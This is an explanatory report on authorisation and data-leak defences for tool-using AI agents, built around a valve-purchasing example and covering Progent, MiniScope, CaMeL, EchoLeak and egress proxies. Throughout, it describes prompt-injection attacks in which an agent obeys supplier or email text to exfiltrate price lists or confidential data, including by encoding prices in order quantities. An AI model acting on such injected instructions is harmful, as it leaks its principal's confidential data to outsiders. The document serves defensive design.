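Scopes tend to be coarse. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) counted the operations and scopes of ten widely used applications. Gmail had 10 scopes for 79 operations, and Dropbox had 13 for 120. Slack was finer, with 84 scopes for 247 operations, but its standard permission to send messages typically covers any user in the workspace. A scope generally restricts which operation an agent may call, but not the recipient, supplier or amount. The manufacturer could define a scope called `orders.draft.under2000`, but it would need another for every limit and every set of suppliers.

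Developers also request more permissions than they need. Zhu and colleagues examined the connectors through which ChatGPT and Claude reach other services, and found six with excess permissions. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, advertised read-only functions but requested permission to change and delete emails. Its scopes allowed 50 operations, when 32 would have been enough. Misleading scope names are part of the problem. Microsoft Outlook's `Mail.Read` is not a subset of `Mail.ReadWrite` in the hierarchy that Zhu and colleagues reconstructed, although the names suggest it is.

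*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that an agent start with minimal scopes and request more as needed. This keeps unused scopes out of the first token but does not reduce what each scope permits.

### Rich Authorization Requests and transaction tokens

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9396, replace or supplement the scope string with structured data. The purchasing agent could send the authorisation server this request:

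```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "purchase_order",
      "locations": ["https://purchasing.pumps.example"],
      "actions": ["draft"],
      "suppliers": ["S-104", "S-233", "S-310"],
      "max_amount": { "currency": "GBP", "value": "2000.00" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The server can show these details to the buyer, who may approve them or approve less. It then makes the granted details available to the purchasing system, for example inside the access token. The standard defines the general format and a few common fields, such as `actions` and `locations`. The manufacturer has to define `suppliers` and `max_amount` itself, and the purchasing system has to enforce them. A supplier's system would probably use different fields to express the same limits.

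The resulting token is precise, but its contents are fixed. Ibrahim and Li object that agents can generate actions that nobody listed when the token was issued. If the agent discovers halfway through its task that it also needs a delivery schedule, it has to request another token.

Transaction tokens narrow authority later, inside the service that receives a request. The purchasing system may use several smaller programs to check stock, look up the supplier and store the order. If they pass the agent's access token among themselves, a copy could end up in a log file, and a thief could use it to start a new order for a different amount.

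Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the receiving service exchange the access token for a transaction token before calling other programs. The new token carries the identities, a unique transaction identifier and details such as the amount. It is typically short-lived, and nobody can use it for another transaction or with a different amount. This protects a £1,800 order from tampering after it enters the purchasing system. The agent's access token stays as broad as before, so transaction tokens do not stop the agent from requesting the wrong order.

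### A policy decision on each tool call

A policy decision point can apply the whole intersection rule each time the model requests a tool, much as TACACS+ authorises each router command. Common agent software often lacks this check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can request, but by default none authorises each call based on its actual arguments.

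Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used program for making such decisions, with rules in a language called Rego. A rule for the valve task might read:

```rego
package purchasing

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "draft_order"
    input.amount <= data.users[input.user].order_limit
    input.amount <= data.agents[input.agent].draft_limit
    input.amount <= input.task.max_amount
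    input.supplier in input.task.suppliers
    time.now_ns() < input.task.expires_ns
}
```

A rule allows a request only if every line in it holds, and a request that matches no rule is denied. The amount and supplier come from the model's tool call, but the task's limits have to come from a signed token or a stored grant. If the program also copied the limits from the model's output, a prompt injection could raise both the order amount and the limit.

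InfoQ's gateway, a reference design for managing cloud infrastructure, follows this pattern. An agent submits a proposed change, and the gateway checks its format and sends OPA the agent's identity, the plan and the time. If OPA approves, a short-lived program carries out the change in an isolated environment. The sample policy restricts one agent to non-production systems, accepts only registered plans, blocks plans that destroy infrastructure and permits changes only during weekday working hours.

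The sample also shows how easily a policy can differ from what its author intended. The article gives the working hours in UTC, but the code uses New York time. The rule against destructive plans checks only whether the file's name ends in `-destroy.plan`. OPA checks a hash of the plan, but the article acknowledges that the program that runs afterwards has no cryptographic proof that it is running the same plan. OPA's decision therefore doesn't protect the system if a different plan runs.

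Checks can also cover more than the call itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which to apply least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires:

- which tools the model can see
- whether the current step needs the chosen tool
- which arguments the call may contain
- how much of the result goes back to the model
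- how much authority a sub-agent receives

The fourth level is easy to overlook. If the contract store returns only the valve price instead of the whole contract, the agent has less information it could leak.

### Attenuation and macaroons

When one agent passes work to another, the second should receive no more authority than the first had, and usually less. This rule is called attenuation. OAuth token exchange can produce a narrower token at each step, but the agent has to contact the authorisation server, and the narrowing depends on the server's policy.

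Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, let any holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer. They rely on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Without the key, nobody can compute the code for a new message, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. Each added restriction uses the previous signature as its key:

```text
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 8841")
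s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = draft")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 2000 GBP")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "supplier = S-104")
```

1. The purchasing system computes `s0` with a secret key `K`, adds the first restriction and gives the purchasing agent's program the identifier, the restriction and `s1`. It keeps `K` and `s0` to itself.
2. The program adds the £2,000 limit, which produces `s2`.
3. To hand a single order to an order-writing agent, the program adds the supplier and passes on the identifier, all three restrictions and `s3`, but none of the earlier signatures.
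4. When the order-writing agent presents the macaroon, the purchasing system starts from `K`, recomputes the chain and compares the result with `s3`. It then checks the request against every restriction.

To remove the supplier restriction, the order-writing agent would need `s2`, which it cannot calculate from `s3`. It could add a line that permits orders up to £50,000, but the £2,000 limit would still apply.

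A basic macaroon works for anyone who holds it, so the agents need to protect it in storage and transit. Only a party with `K` can verify it, which suits a single service better than a group of companies. The purchasing agent keeps its broader macaroon, and if both agents run in the same process, the order-writing agent may be able to reach it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) therefore requires separate credential stores for sub-agents that share a process.

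Ibrahim and Li instead keep delegations in a central graph that the service checks at each request. A change to the graph can affect every agent down the chain, which is not possible with a macaroon already in circulation. However, the service must be able to reach the central system to make each decision.

Neither design determines how narrow each step's permissions should be. In *Authority Is Not a String*, the model that decides to delegate a subtask also proposes the sub-agent's permissions. The program caps these at a limit set for the whole task before the agent reads any files or tool output. A bad proposal may give a sub-agent more permissions than its subtask needs, but never more than the task's limit.

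### Progent: rules that change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for each task and conventional software to enforce them. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

In their running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice. At first, the policy permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs more tools. But one of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Alice's request and the injected instruction both reach the agent in tool results.

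Progent lets the model propose a new policy after a tool result, then compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

that is, when it allows nothing new. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, makes the comparison. Restricting Slack messages to the user's own account passes automatically. Adding permission to send email requires approval, even if the new policy also removes other permissions.

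On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, Progent cut the success rate of prompt injection attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as without Progent. Both the agent and the policy writer used GPT-4o, now an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5%, so there is less for Progent to block when the agent uses a newer model.

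Those main results came from a setting that automatically approved every expansion, to simulate a careless user. They therefore measure how well the model wrote policies, and provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee. The first policy, with no later changes, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do.

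*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that malicious tool results could lead Progent's updates to relax its restrictions. The solver addresses this objection only if someone reviews the expansions. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the task's permissions. If a quote persuaded the purchasing agent to prefer one supplier's valves, every rule would allow the resulting order.

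### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes

MiniScope works with the scopes that services already offer. Zhu and colleagues build a hierarchy by comparing the operations each scope allows: if one scope's operations are a subset of another's, it sits below the other. The agent submits a plan of its tool calls, and a solver selects scopes to minimise

Σ cost(v) · x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 otherwise, and the selected scopes must together permit every call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. MiniScope asks the user to approve any scopes that the agent doesn't already have, then checks each call and adds the user's credentials itself.

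MiniScope added little delay in tests on the ten applications, which used requests generated by a language model. For tasks that spanned several applications, the average time rose from 4.9 to 5.2 seconds. When GPT-5 chose the scopes instead, the same tasks took 20.5 seconds. The leading commercial models found the smallest set of scopes in 70–83% of cases and mostly erred by requesting too much.

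In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, MiniScope asked for confirmation in 18–60% of cases, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. A simulated user guided by security advice received a quarter as many confirmation requests as they would have if each operation had required a separate decision.

MiniScope cannot limit an agent more finely than the available scopes allow. It could confine the purchasing agent to drafting orders, but the £2,000 cap would need a rule on arguments, such as Progent's. Its cost measure also counts deleting a mailbox and reading a label as one operation each, though Zhu and colleagues allow other measures. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* raises the deeper problem that there may be no single smallest set of scopes. One scope might let the agent read every contract, while another lets it read and edit only the valve contracts.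 Neither contains the other, so the choice depends on whether the manufacturer worries more about leaks or about unwanted changes.

### Who turns the task into permissions

A solver can work out which scopes a list of calls requires, but deciding which calls a task justifies is harder. The buyer's request might be "get 400 valves from one of our usual suppliers". The £2,000 limit and the supplier's name are both missing, so somebody or something has to fill them in.

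Either a person or a language model can write the rules. On ASB, hand-written Progent policies stopped every attack, but they relied on human knowledge of which tools to trust, and few buyers could write such policies for each order. A language model is quicker, and it is safest when it sees only the user's request, because an outsider has not yet had a chance to influence the model. Even then, the request may be ambiguous or include text the user pasted from elsewhere. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* raises both concerns about PAuth, a system that derives permissions from natural-language descriptions of a task.

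A model given only the request also can't predict what the agent will find. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting new information influence a decision but not grant authority. The manufacturer's supplier directory can establish who the "usual suppliers" are, since the company maintains it for that purpose. A supplier's quote can establish a price or a delivery date. If the quote also includes a request for the other suppliers' prices, that request has no authority, even if it comes with a reasonable explanation.

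Users can approve permissions beyond the original request, as in Progent and MiniScope, but they make mistakes and tire of prompts. Researchers have no agreed way to weigh these drawbacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues for measuring wrongly refused calls, delay and the burden on users alongside blocked attacks, because a system that refused every call would get a perfect score if only blocked attacks counted.

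For now, it is sensible to let a model propose the task's limits from the buyer's request, while the purchasing department sets the agent's own limits in advance. If the model interprets the request too broadly and proposes a limit of £20,000, the agent still can't draft an order above its own limit of £5,000.

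## Manipulation through the content an agent reads

A cap on draft orders limits what the purchasing agent can spend, but the agent can also do harm with what it has read. By the time it compares quotes, it has read the manufacturer's internal list of the prices it pays each supplier. It can also email the three suppliers, because getting a usable quote often takes a few messages.

If the third supplier's quote contains an instruction to send back that price list and the agent follows it, the prices go out in an ordinary reply while each control works as designed:

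| Control | What it establishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier portal login | The third supplier's agent uploaded the file | Correct |
| Workload credential | The purchasing agent is making the calls | Correct |
| Access token | The agent is acting for the buyer, who may read the prices | Correct |
| Policy on each tool call | The agent may email this supplier during the task | Allowed |
| Log | The agent emailed the supplier at 10:07 for the buyer | Accurate |

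Only the policy check could have stopped the email, and little about the email would have triggered it. The recipient was one of the three suppliers named in the task, and the message body was free text. A filter might catch a pasted copy of the price list, but it would probably miss a remark that the other two suppliers are about 4% cheaper.

Sometimes the organisation sets the right limit, but the limit doesn't reach the service that should enforce it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The system then issues a credential with a general permission to send mail. The mail service validates that credential correctly, but it can't enforce limits that the credential doesn't contain.

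The log correctly records the sender, the recipient and the time, so an investigator would see that the buyer's agent wrote to a supplier on the buyer's behalf. The investigator would see the supplier's part in it only if the log also included what the model had read before the call.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, gave this kind of failure its name. It describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translated customers' code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write files in its own directory. That directory held the compiler's usage statistics and also the company's billing records.

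Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write to it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a particular write. He finds fault with the obvious repairs. Blocking all writes to the compiler's own directory would have stopped people who had good reasons to write there. The billing file was not the only sensitive one, so blocking files by name would have required a list that somebody had to update whenever a new one appeared.

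His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its use. A customer who wants output in a file gives the compiler a capability for that file, so a customer with no access to the billing records cannot give it one for those records.

The intersection rule offers similar protection against an agent's own user, but not against the supplier. The buyer and the agent are both allowed to read the prices, and the rule does not include the supplier's permissions.

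Language models also make the confusion harder to repair. Hardy's compiler kept the customer's file name separate from its instructions, so programmers could change how it handled that name. A model receives the developer's instructions, the buyer's request and the supplier's quote in one stream. Nobody can restrict the calls prompted by the supplier's text to the supplier's authority, because neither the model nor the program around it has a reliable record of which sentence led to which call.

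### The NCSC's position

Many security engineers first thought prompt injection was a variant of SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries reliably prevent that attack by passing the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so the database never runs the contents as a command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no such cure may ever exist for language models. A model does not distinguish between data and instructions; it only predicts the next token from the text so far. He therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike an ordinary confused deputy, which engineers can fix.

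He wants designers to assume that some attacks will succeed. If a model can call a tool, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to that tool, so conventional software has to limit the damage. Marking outside text as data makes attacks harder. He is sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction endlessly. He suggests that a language model may not suit the job if the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

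### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from the emails and files they can open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack, which the research group Aim Labs discovered. An outsider with no account at the organisation could email an employee instructions written to look like normal business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal material and follow the instructions. Its answer then caused the employee's own software to send confidential details to the attacker, without the employee clicking anything.

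Anything that Copilot could retrieve for that employee was at risk, including internal files and messages. Copilot did not need to exceed the employee's permissions. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, its filter on links in answers and its restriction on outside addresses.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the flaw had a critical severity score of 9.3, and Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild. GCVE's public vulnerability record (2025) also lists no exploitation, but it rates the attack as automatable and its technical impact as total.

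Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began removing certain links and embedded images from outside content. Its patches also reportedly let organisations block Copilot from reading outside messages in some contexts. Blocking these messages restores a boundary, but Copilot may then miss a supplier email that answers an employee's question.

The fix closed this route out of Copilot without changing how the model reads text. A 2026 Microsoft entry, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, describes another flaw in nearly the same words. Microsoft had also fixed that flaw before publishing the entry.

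### Attack success rates in 2026

Developers now publish how often prompt injection works, mainly in system cards, which report pre-release tests of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives results for several kinds of work. The defences in the table are probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. For browser use, they also include a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call.

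| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successes without these defences | Successes with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, in 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, in 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, in 38 of 40 | 12.80%, in 36 of 40 |
| Operating a graphical interface | 200 | 0.07%, in 2 of 14 | 0.07%, in 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 2.64%, in 10 of 110 | 0%, in 0 of 110 |

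The attacker in the first three tests was an automated tool that the security company Gray Swan built and optimised on the same scenarios used in the tests. A real attacker seldom knows the target that well, and Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The browser test was less demanding in one respect, because its attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the newer one.

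The coding figures also mostly describe Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a safety classifier flags a request as related to cyberattacks. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, including every request in which an attack succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. An organisation could therefore choose an agent for one model's robustness and have another model answer many of its requests, without any change to the agent's workload identity.

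Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that compares models from several developers. It created the benchmark with those developers and with British and American government institutes. The version in the September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, taken from public competitions. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result at 9.2%, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's models ran without the probes, while some of the others may have had extra safeguards, so this difference probably does not favour Anthropic.

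Scores also depend on how recently the test was updated. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, on a set with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The Decoder's headline is based on a different result, in which no attack worked across 129 browser scenarios. The article also notes that OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

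Still, the improvement within 2026 looks large. In February, a single manipulation attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In the September test of the same kind of work, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded. The two tests may have used different scenarios and attackers, which would account for some of the drop.

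### How a low rate adds up

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success, and 500 give 92%. An attacker can spread these attempts across many targets, whereas a supplier that uploaded 500 slightly different quotes to the same target would attract attention. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it.

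Real attempts are not independent. If every attempt in the coding tests had the same 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts on each scenario would break about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but only 18 were broken. Some scenarios were never broken and others were broken repeatedly, so an average rate can be far too high or far too low for a particular agent. The manufacturer would learn more from testing its own purchasing agent, with its own tools and documents, than from any published average.

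A score of zero does not rule out successful attacks either. The browser test consisted of 1,100 attempts. Assuming independence again, a true success rate of 0.27% would still produce no successes in about one such test in twenty, and 500 attempts at that rate would have a 74% chance of at least one success. This is a pessimistic reading of a good result, but a company protecting its price list against thousands of outside documents has reason to consider it.

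### Information-flow control

Information-flow control is meant to prevent data leaks even when an injection succeeds. It labels each piece of data with its source and permitted recipients, carries the labels through every computation, and blocks data from being sent to any destination its label doesn't allow.

Let R(x) be the parties that may receive a piece of data x, and S(x) the sources that have influenced it. When a computation combines x and y into z,

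R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

S(z) = S(x) ∪ S(y)

The result may go only to parties that could have received both inputs, and it counts as influenced by everyone who influenced either. In the valve task, the labels might be:

| Data | May go to | Influenced by |
|---|---|---|
| Valve specification | Manufacturer, all three suppliers | Buyer |
| Internal price list | Manufacturer | Purchasing department |
| Third supplier's quote | Manufacturer, third supplier | Third supplier |
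| Reply based on all of these | Manufacturer | Buyer, purchasing department, third supplier |

The system blocks the reply to the third supplier because that supplier is missing from the second column. It would block the remark that the other two are 4% cheaper just as it would block a pasted price list, because it doesn't have to recognise the injection or judge the wording.

The third column guards against a different harm. The manufacturer could let a supplier's text influence the price in a draft order but not the bank account for payment. This half of the method is closest to Hardy's problem. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally defined what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks and related this definition to the integrity side of information-flow control, which tracks influence.

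Work sometimes requires exceptions. The buyer may release restricted data on purpose (declassification) to tell a supplier what price it has to beat, or may check the bank account given in a quote by phoning and then approve it for payment (endorsement). Zhou and Zhang warn that restricting the form of an answer does not make it safe to act on. If an agent checks an outside document to see whether a draft is approved for release, even a one-word "yes" could lead it to send confidential data out of the organisation, so the system has to check who has the right to give that answer.

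Official guidance is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from NIST, proposes tracking the origin of prompts and input data to inform decisions about an agent's actions. The draft also asks the public which controls would limit the damage after an injection, and how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several places. The label formula can determine this sensitivity only if someone labelled the original data correctly.

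The formula is also strict when a language model combines the data. Any word in the model's input can affect any word in its output, so the output must carry the labels of everything in the input. Once the price list is in the input, the agent cannot even email a supplier to confirm a delivery address. After a few tool results, an agent under these rules may be unable to send anything to anyone outside the organisation.

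### CaMeL and FIDES

The systems CaMeL and FIDES reduce this problem by keeping some of the data out of the main model's input. David C cites CaMeL's 2025 paper, by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on preventing injection through design.

CaMeL separates planning from reading. One model sees the user's request and writes a short program for the task, before anyone opens an outside document. For a simplified version of the valve task, it might write:

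```python
quote = read_quote("S-310")
offer = extract(quote, ["unit_price", "delivery_date"])
draft_order("S-310", quantity=400, price=offer.unit_price)
```

A second model, which cannot call tools, reads the quote and carries out the `extract` step. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program, records which values depend on which sources, and checks a policy before each tool call. The instruction in the quote can make the second model return a wrong price or date, but it cannot make the program email the price list, because the program has no step that does this and the second model cannot add one.

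FIDES keeps the agent's usual loop and tracks confidentiality and integrity labels as the agent runs. Trusted code around each tool labels the results. The system can store an untrusted result outside the planning model's input and give the model a reference to it, which is often enough to pass the data on to another tool. If the model needs to read the data, the system adds it to the model's input, and the labels on the model's later output become more restrictive. The agent can then respond to what it finds, but the system refuses more of its later calls.

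One drawback of CaMeL is that many tasks can't be planned until someone has read some outside text. If the buyer asks the agent to "sort out whatever the supplier is complaining about", no model can write that program in advance. Splitting the work also takes extra model calls. FIDES handles more open-ended requests, but the more outside text its planning model has to inspect, the closer the agent comes to being unable to send anything.

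Zhou and Zhang's survey describes later systems that extend the idea to settings the original designs handled poorly. GAAP keeps a record of disclosures from one task to the next. SPIDES labels the parts of a web page and checks the agent's clicks and typing. Multi-CaMeL passes instructions and tool data between agents through separate channels. When a policy blocks a task, APPA can try another route in an isolated branch.

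LLMbda provides machine-checked proofs that protected inputs can affect what an outsider observes only in limited ways. The proofs apply to a formal model of the agent, so a real deployment also needs correct labels and an accurate description of each tool. For example, a supplier-lookup tool might start forwarding its queries to an outside company while its name and arguments stay the same, and every policy based on its old behaviour would then be wrong. SafeFlow relies on a language model to annotate risks, so it partly trusts the kind of component that the other designs try not to trust.

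None of this prevents a document from corrupting a decision it is meant to inform. David C gives the example of a CV with hidden instructions for a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The model is supposed to read the CV and base its score on it, and no data leaves the organisation. So neither labels nor Progent's rules would stop a quote from biasing the purchasing agent towards one supplier's valves.

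### Private data, untrusted content and outward communication

Few organisations have a working label system, and a simpler rule covers much of the same danger. An agent should not have all of the following in one session:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that outsiders can write
- a way to send information outside

The programmer Simon Willison, who has written about prompt injection since 2022, calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". To steal data, an attacker needs something worth taking, a way to give the agent an instruction, and a way to receive the result. The purchasing agent has all three, as Copilot did in the EchoLeak case.

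Administrators can apply the rule by checking an agent's tools and permissions, without labelling documents. The rule allows an agent that reads contracts and quotes but cannot contact anyone outside the organisation. It also allows one that reads quotes and replies to suppliers but has no access to the price list. Egress control, which restricts the outside destinations an agent can reach, can remove part of the third condition.

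The rule is easy to break by accident, because outward communication includes more than email. A web search sends its query to an outside company, and a supplier may be able to read the comments on a draft order. The rule also does not cover sabotage. An agent without any outside connection could still delete files or change a delivery address after reading a malicious document, so destructive operations need separate limits.

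### Lowering authority after outside text

Once the purchasing agent has opened a supplier's file, the supplier can influence what the agent does next, so the agent's permissions should reflect that. Under a traditional intranet policy, a valid login would instead fix those permissions for the whole session.

David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. This adds another term to the intersection rule:

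effective authority = U ∩ A ∩ T ∩ C ∩ P

Here P is the set of operations the organisation would allow the party whose text the model has read to perform. If the model has read text from several parties, P contains only the operations that each of them may perform.

Taken literally, the rule would stop the valve purchase. A supplier may read the request for quotes and upload an answer, but it may not draft an order in the manufacturer's purchasing system, so the agent could not do so either. A workable version removes the operations that would do harm if the supplier were in control:

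| Operation | Before opening a quote | After opening a quote |
|---|---|---|
| Read the price list and contracts | Allowed | Refused |
| Email a named supplier | Allowed | Only with the buyer's approval |
| Draft an order of up to £2,000 | Allowed | Allowed, because the buyer approves orders anyway |

If the agent read the price list before the quotes, refusing further access to it achieves nothing, because the prices are already in the model's input. The only remaining protection is the approval rule on email, which works only if the buyer checks the message carefully. The program could instead start a new session after the quotes arrive, with no prices in the model's input, but then the agent couldn't compare the offers with what the company pays now.

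A better arrangement divides the job between two agents. The first reads the quotes but has no access to the price list and no way to send anything. It returns a unit price, a quantity and a delivery date for each supplier. Conventional software checks that these are plausible numbers and dates, and the second agent compares them with the current prices. Because the second agent never sees the suppliers' sentences, it can keep its access to the contracts. A supplier can still lie about its delivery date, but that risk also exists without agents.

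The manufacturer loses some detail this way. A human buyer who read the third quote would notice a footnote offering 10% off orders of 500 valves, or a warning that the seals don't suit hot water. The reading agent has no field for either. A free-text field for remarks would let both through, along with any instruction the supplier wrote there.

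## Outbound access to external services

Dividing the valve job between two agents keeps the suppliers' text away from the price list, but some of the manufacturer's software still has to contact the suppliers. These connections go out from the company, whereas extranet connections come in. The manufacturer checks the login, sets the permissions and keeps the log on its supplier portal, but the supplier does all three when the purchasing agent calls the supplier's web service. The agent can send out anything it has read inside the company, and it receives text that the supplier wrote.

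The manufacturer controls a request only until it leaves the network, so its own checks have to come before that point. Suppose the third supplier runs a stock-checking service at `api.valves.example`. Before drafting an order, the purchasing agent asks whether 400 valves are available:

```http
POST /stock-checks HTTP/1.1
Host: api.valves.example
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "part": "BV-50",
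  "quantity": 400,
  "notes": "Delivery to the main works by 15 January"
}
```

### The network rule and the allow-list

The first control is a firewall rule that lets the agent's machine make outside connections only through an egress proxy, a server that contacts the internet on behalf of internal software. Developers normally configure a program to use a proxy, but a script written by the agent could ignore that setting. The firewall would then block the script's connection.

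The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) has published a worked example for an agent called OpenClaw. Its rules drop all outbound traffic that does not pass through NGINX, a web server used here as a proxy. By contrast, an agent in Google Cloud's Agent Runtime has internet access by default. If the customer connects Agent Runtime to a private network, the agent loses direct internet access and must use a proxy to reach the internet. Google's design leaves the network settings to administrators, so agent developers cannot open new routes themselves.

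The proxy then compares `api.valves.example` with a list of permitted destinations and refuses anything that isn't on it. If injected text tells the agent to send the price list to an attacker's server, the proxy blocks the request. But the third supplier's stock service is a permitted destination, so the proxy would let the request through if the text told the agent to send the prices there.

Even a very short list of permitted sites can allow leaks. CNCF's example permits two sites, one of which is the search engine DuckDuckGo, so an agent could send confidential information to DuckDuckGo in its search queries.

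Many companies may also use the same external service at the same address. If the manufacturer allows a file-storage service for its own documents, the agent could upload the price list to an attacker's account there. The proxy can't distinguish the two accounts, because it can normally read only the hostname of an encrypted request, and both accounts share that hostname. To inspect more, the proxy has to decrypt the agent's connection, read the request and forward it over a second encrypted connection to the service. The proxy then handles the readable text of every request, which makes it worth attacking.

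The list should also exclude internal addresses. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious tool server can give an agent's program a web address that leads into the organisation's network. It suggests using an egress proxy to block such destinations and applying the same check to any redirect.

### Credentials, content and the log

Next, the proxy adds the access token for the supplier's service, either itself or through a credential broker, so the agent never holds the token. The proxy should add each token only to requests for the service that issued it, and should remove any credential that the agent supplied. Removing supplied credentials helps with the file-storage problem, because an upload would then go to the manufacturer's account even if injected text contained the attacker's key. This protection fails if the service also accepts keys in a part of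 the request that the proxy doesn't check. The agent can still misuse a valid token in any way the token permits.

The content check is easiest when the request has a fixed form. A stock check needs only a part number and a quantity, so the proxy can confirm that the part is in the catalogue, compare the quantity with the 400 in the task, and delete the `notes` field. Without the quantity comparison, injected text could make the agent signal a price of £4.12 by asking for 412 valves.

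Free text is harder to check. Google Cloud's design screens content with Model Armor, but screening can miss a paraphrased price that information-flow labels would block. The supplier's response also needs checking, so the tool should return only a stock level and a date.

Finally, the proxy logs the request. CNCF's proxy writes one record per request in OpenTelemetry, a common format for such data, so an investigator can match a user's request to the outside calls the agent made for it. The log does not block requests, but a refused destination is a useful warning. If an agent that normally contacts three suppliers tries an unknown server, it may have read an injected instruction. The log also stops at the organisation's boundary, so it can show that the manufacturer sent a part number to the supplier, but not where the supplier sent it next.

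### Internal services with their own internet access

These checks cover only the traffic that goes through the proxy. The agent may also reach internal services that have their own connections to the internet, such as a mail server or a server that downloads software packages. The full set of outside destinations that it can reach is therefore

E = L ∪ D(s₁) ∪ D(s₂) ∪ … ∪ D(sₙ)

Here L is the proxy's allow-list, s₁ to sₙ are the internal services the agent can use, and D(s) is the set of outside destinations to which service s might send something at the agent's request. An allow-list of three suppliers does little to limit where the agent can send data if an internal server will fetch any web page for any caller.

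Other agents count as internal services too. Even if the purchasing agent has no web access, it could reach the web through a research agent. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* warns against trusting all internal agents implicitly and recommends separating them into network zones by risk. A network zone does not verify who is calling, so each agent should also check the caller's identity.

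An organisation can shrink E by giving each shared service its own allow-list. It can also run a separate package server for agents that holds approved packages and has no internet connection. Somebody then has to keep the packages up to date, and an agent that needs a missing package has to wait.

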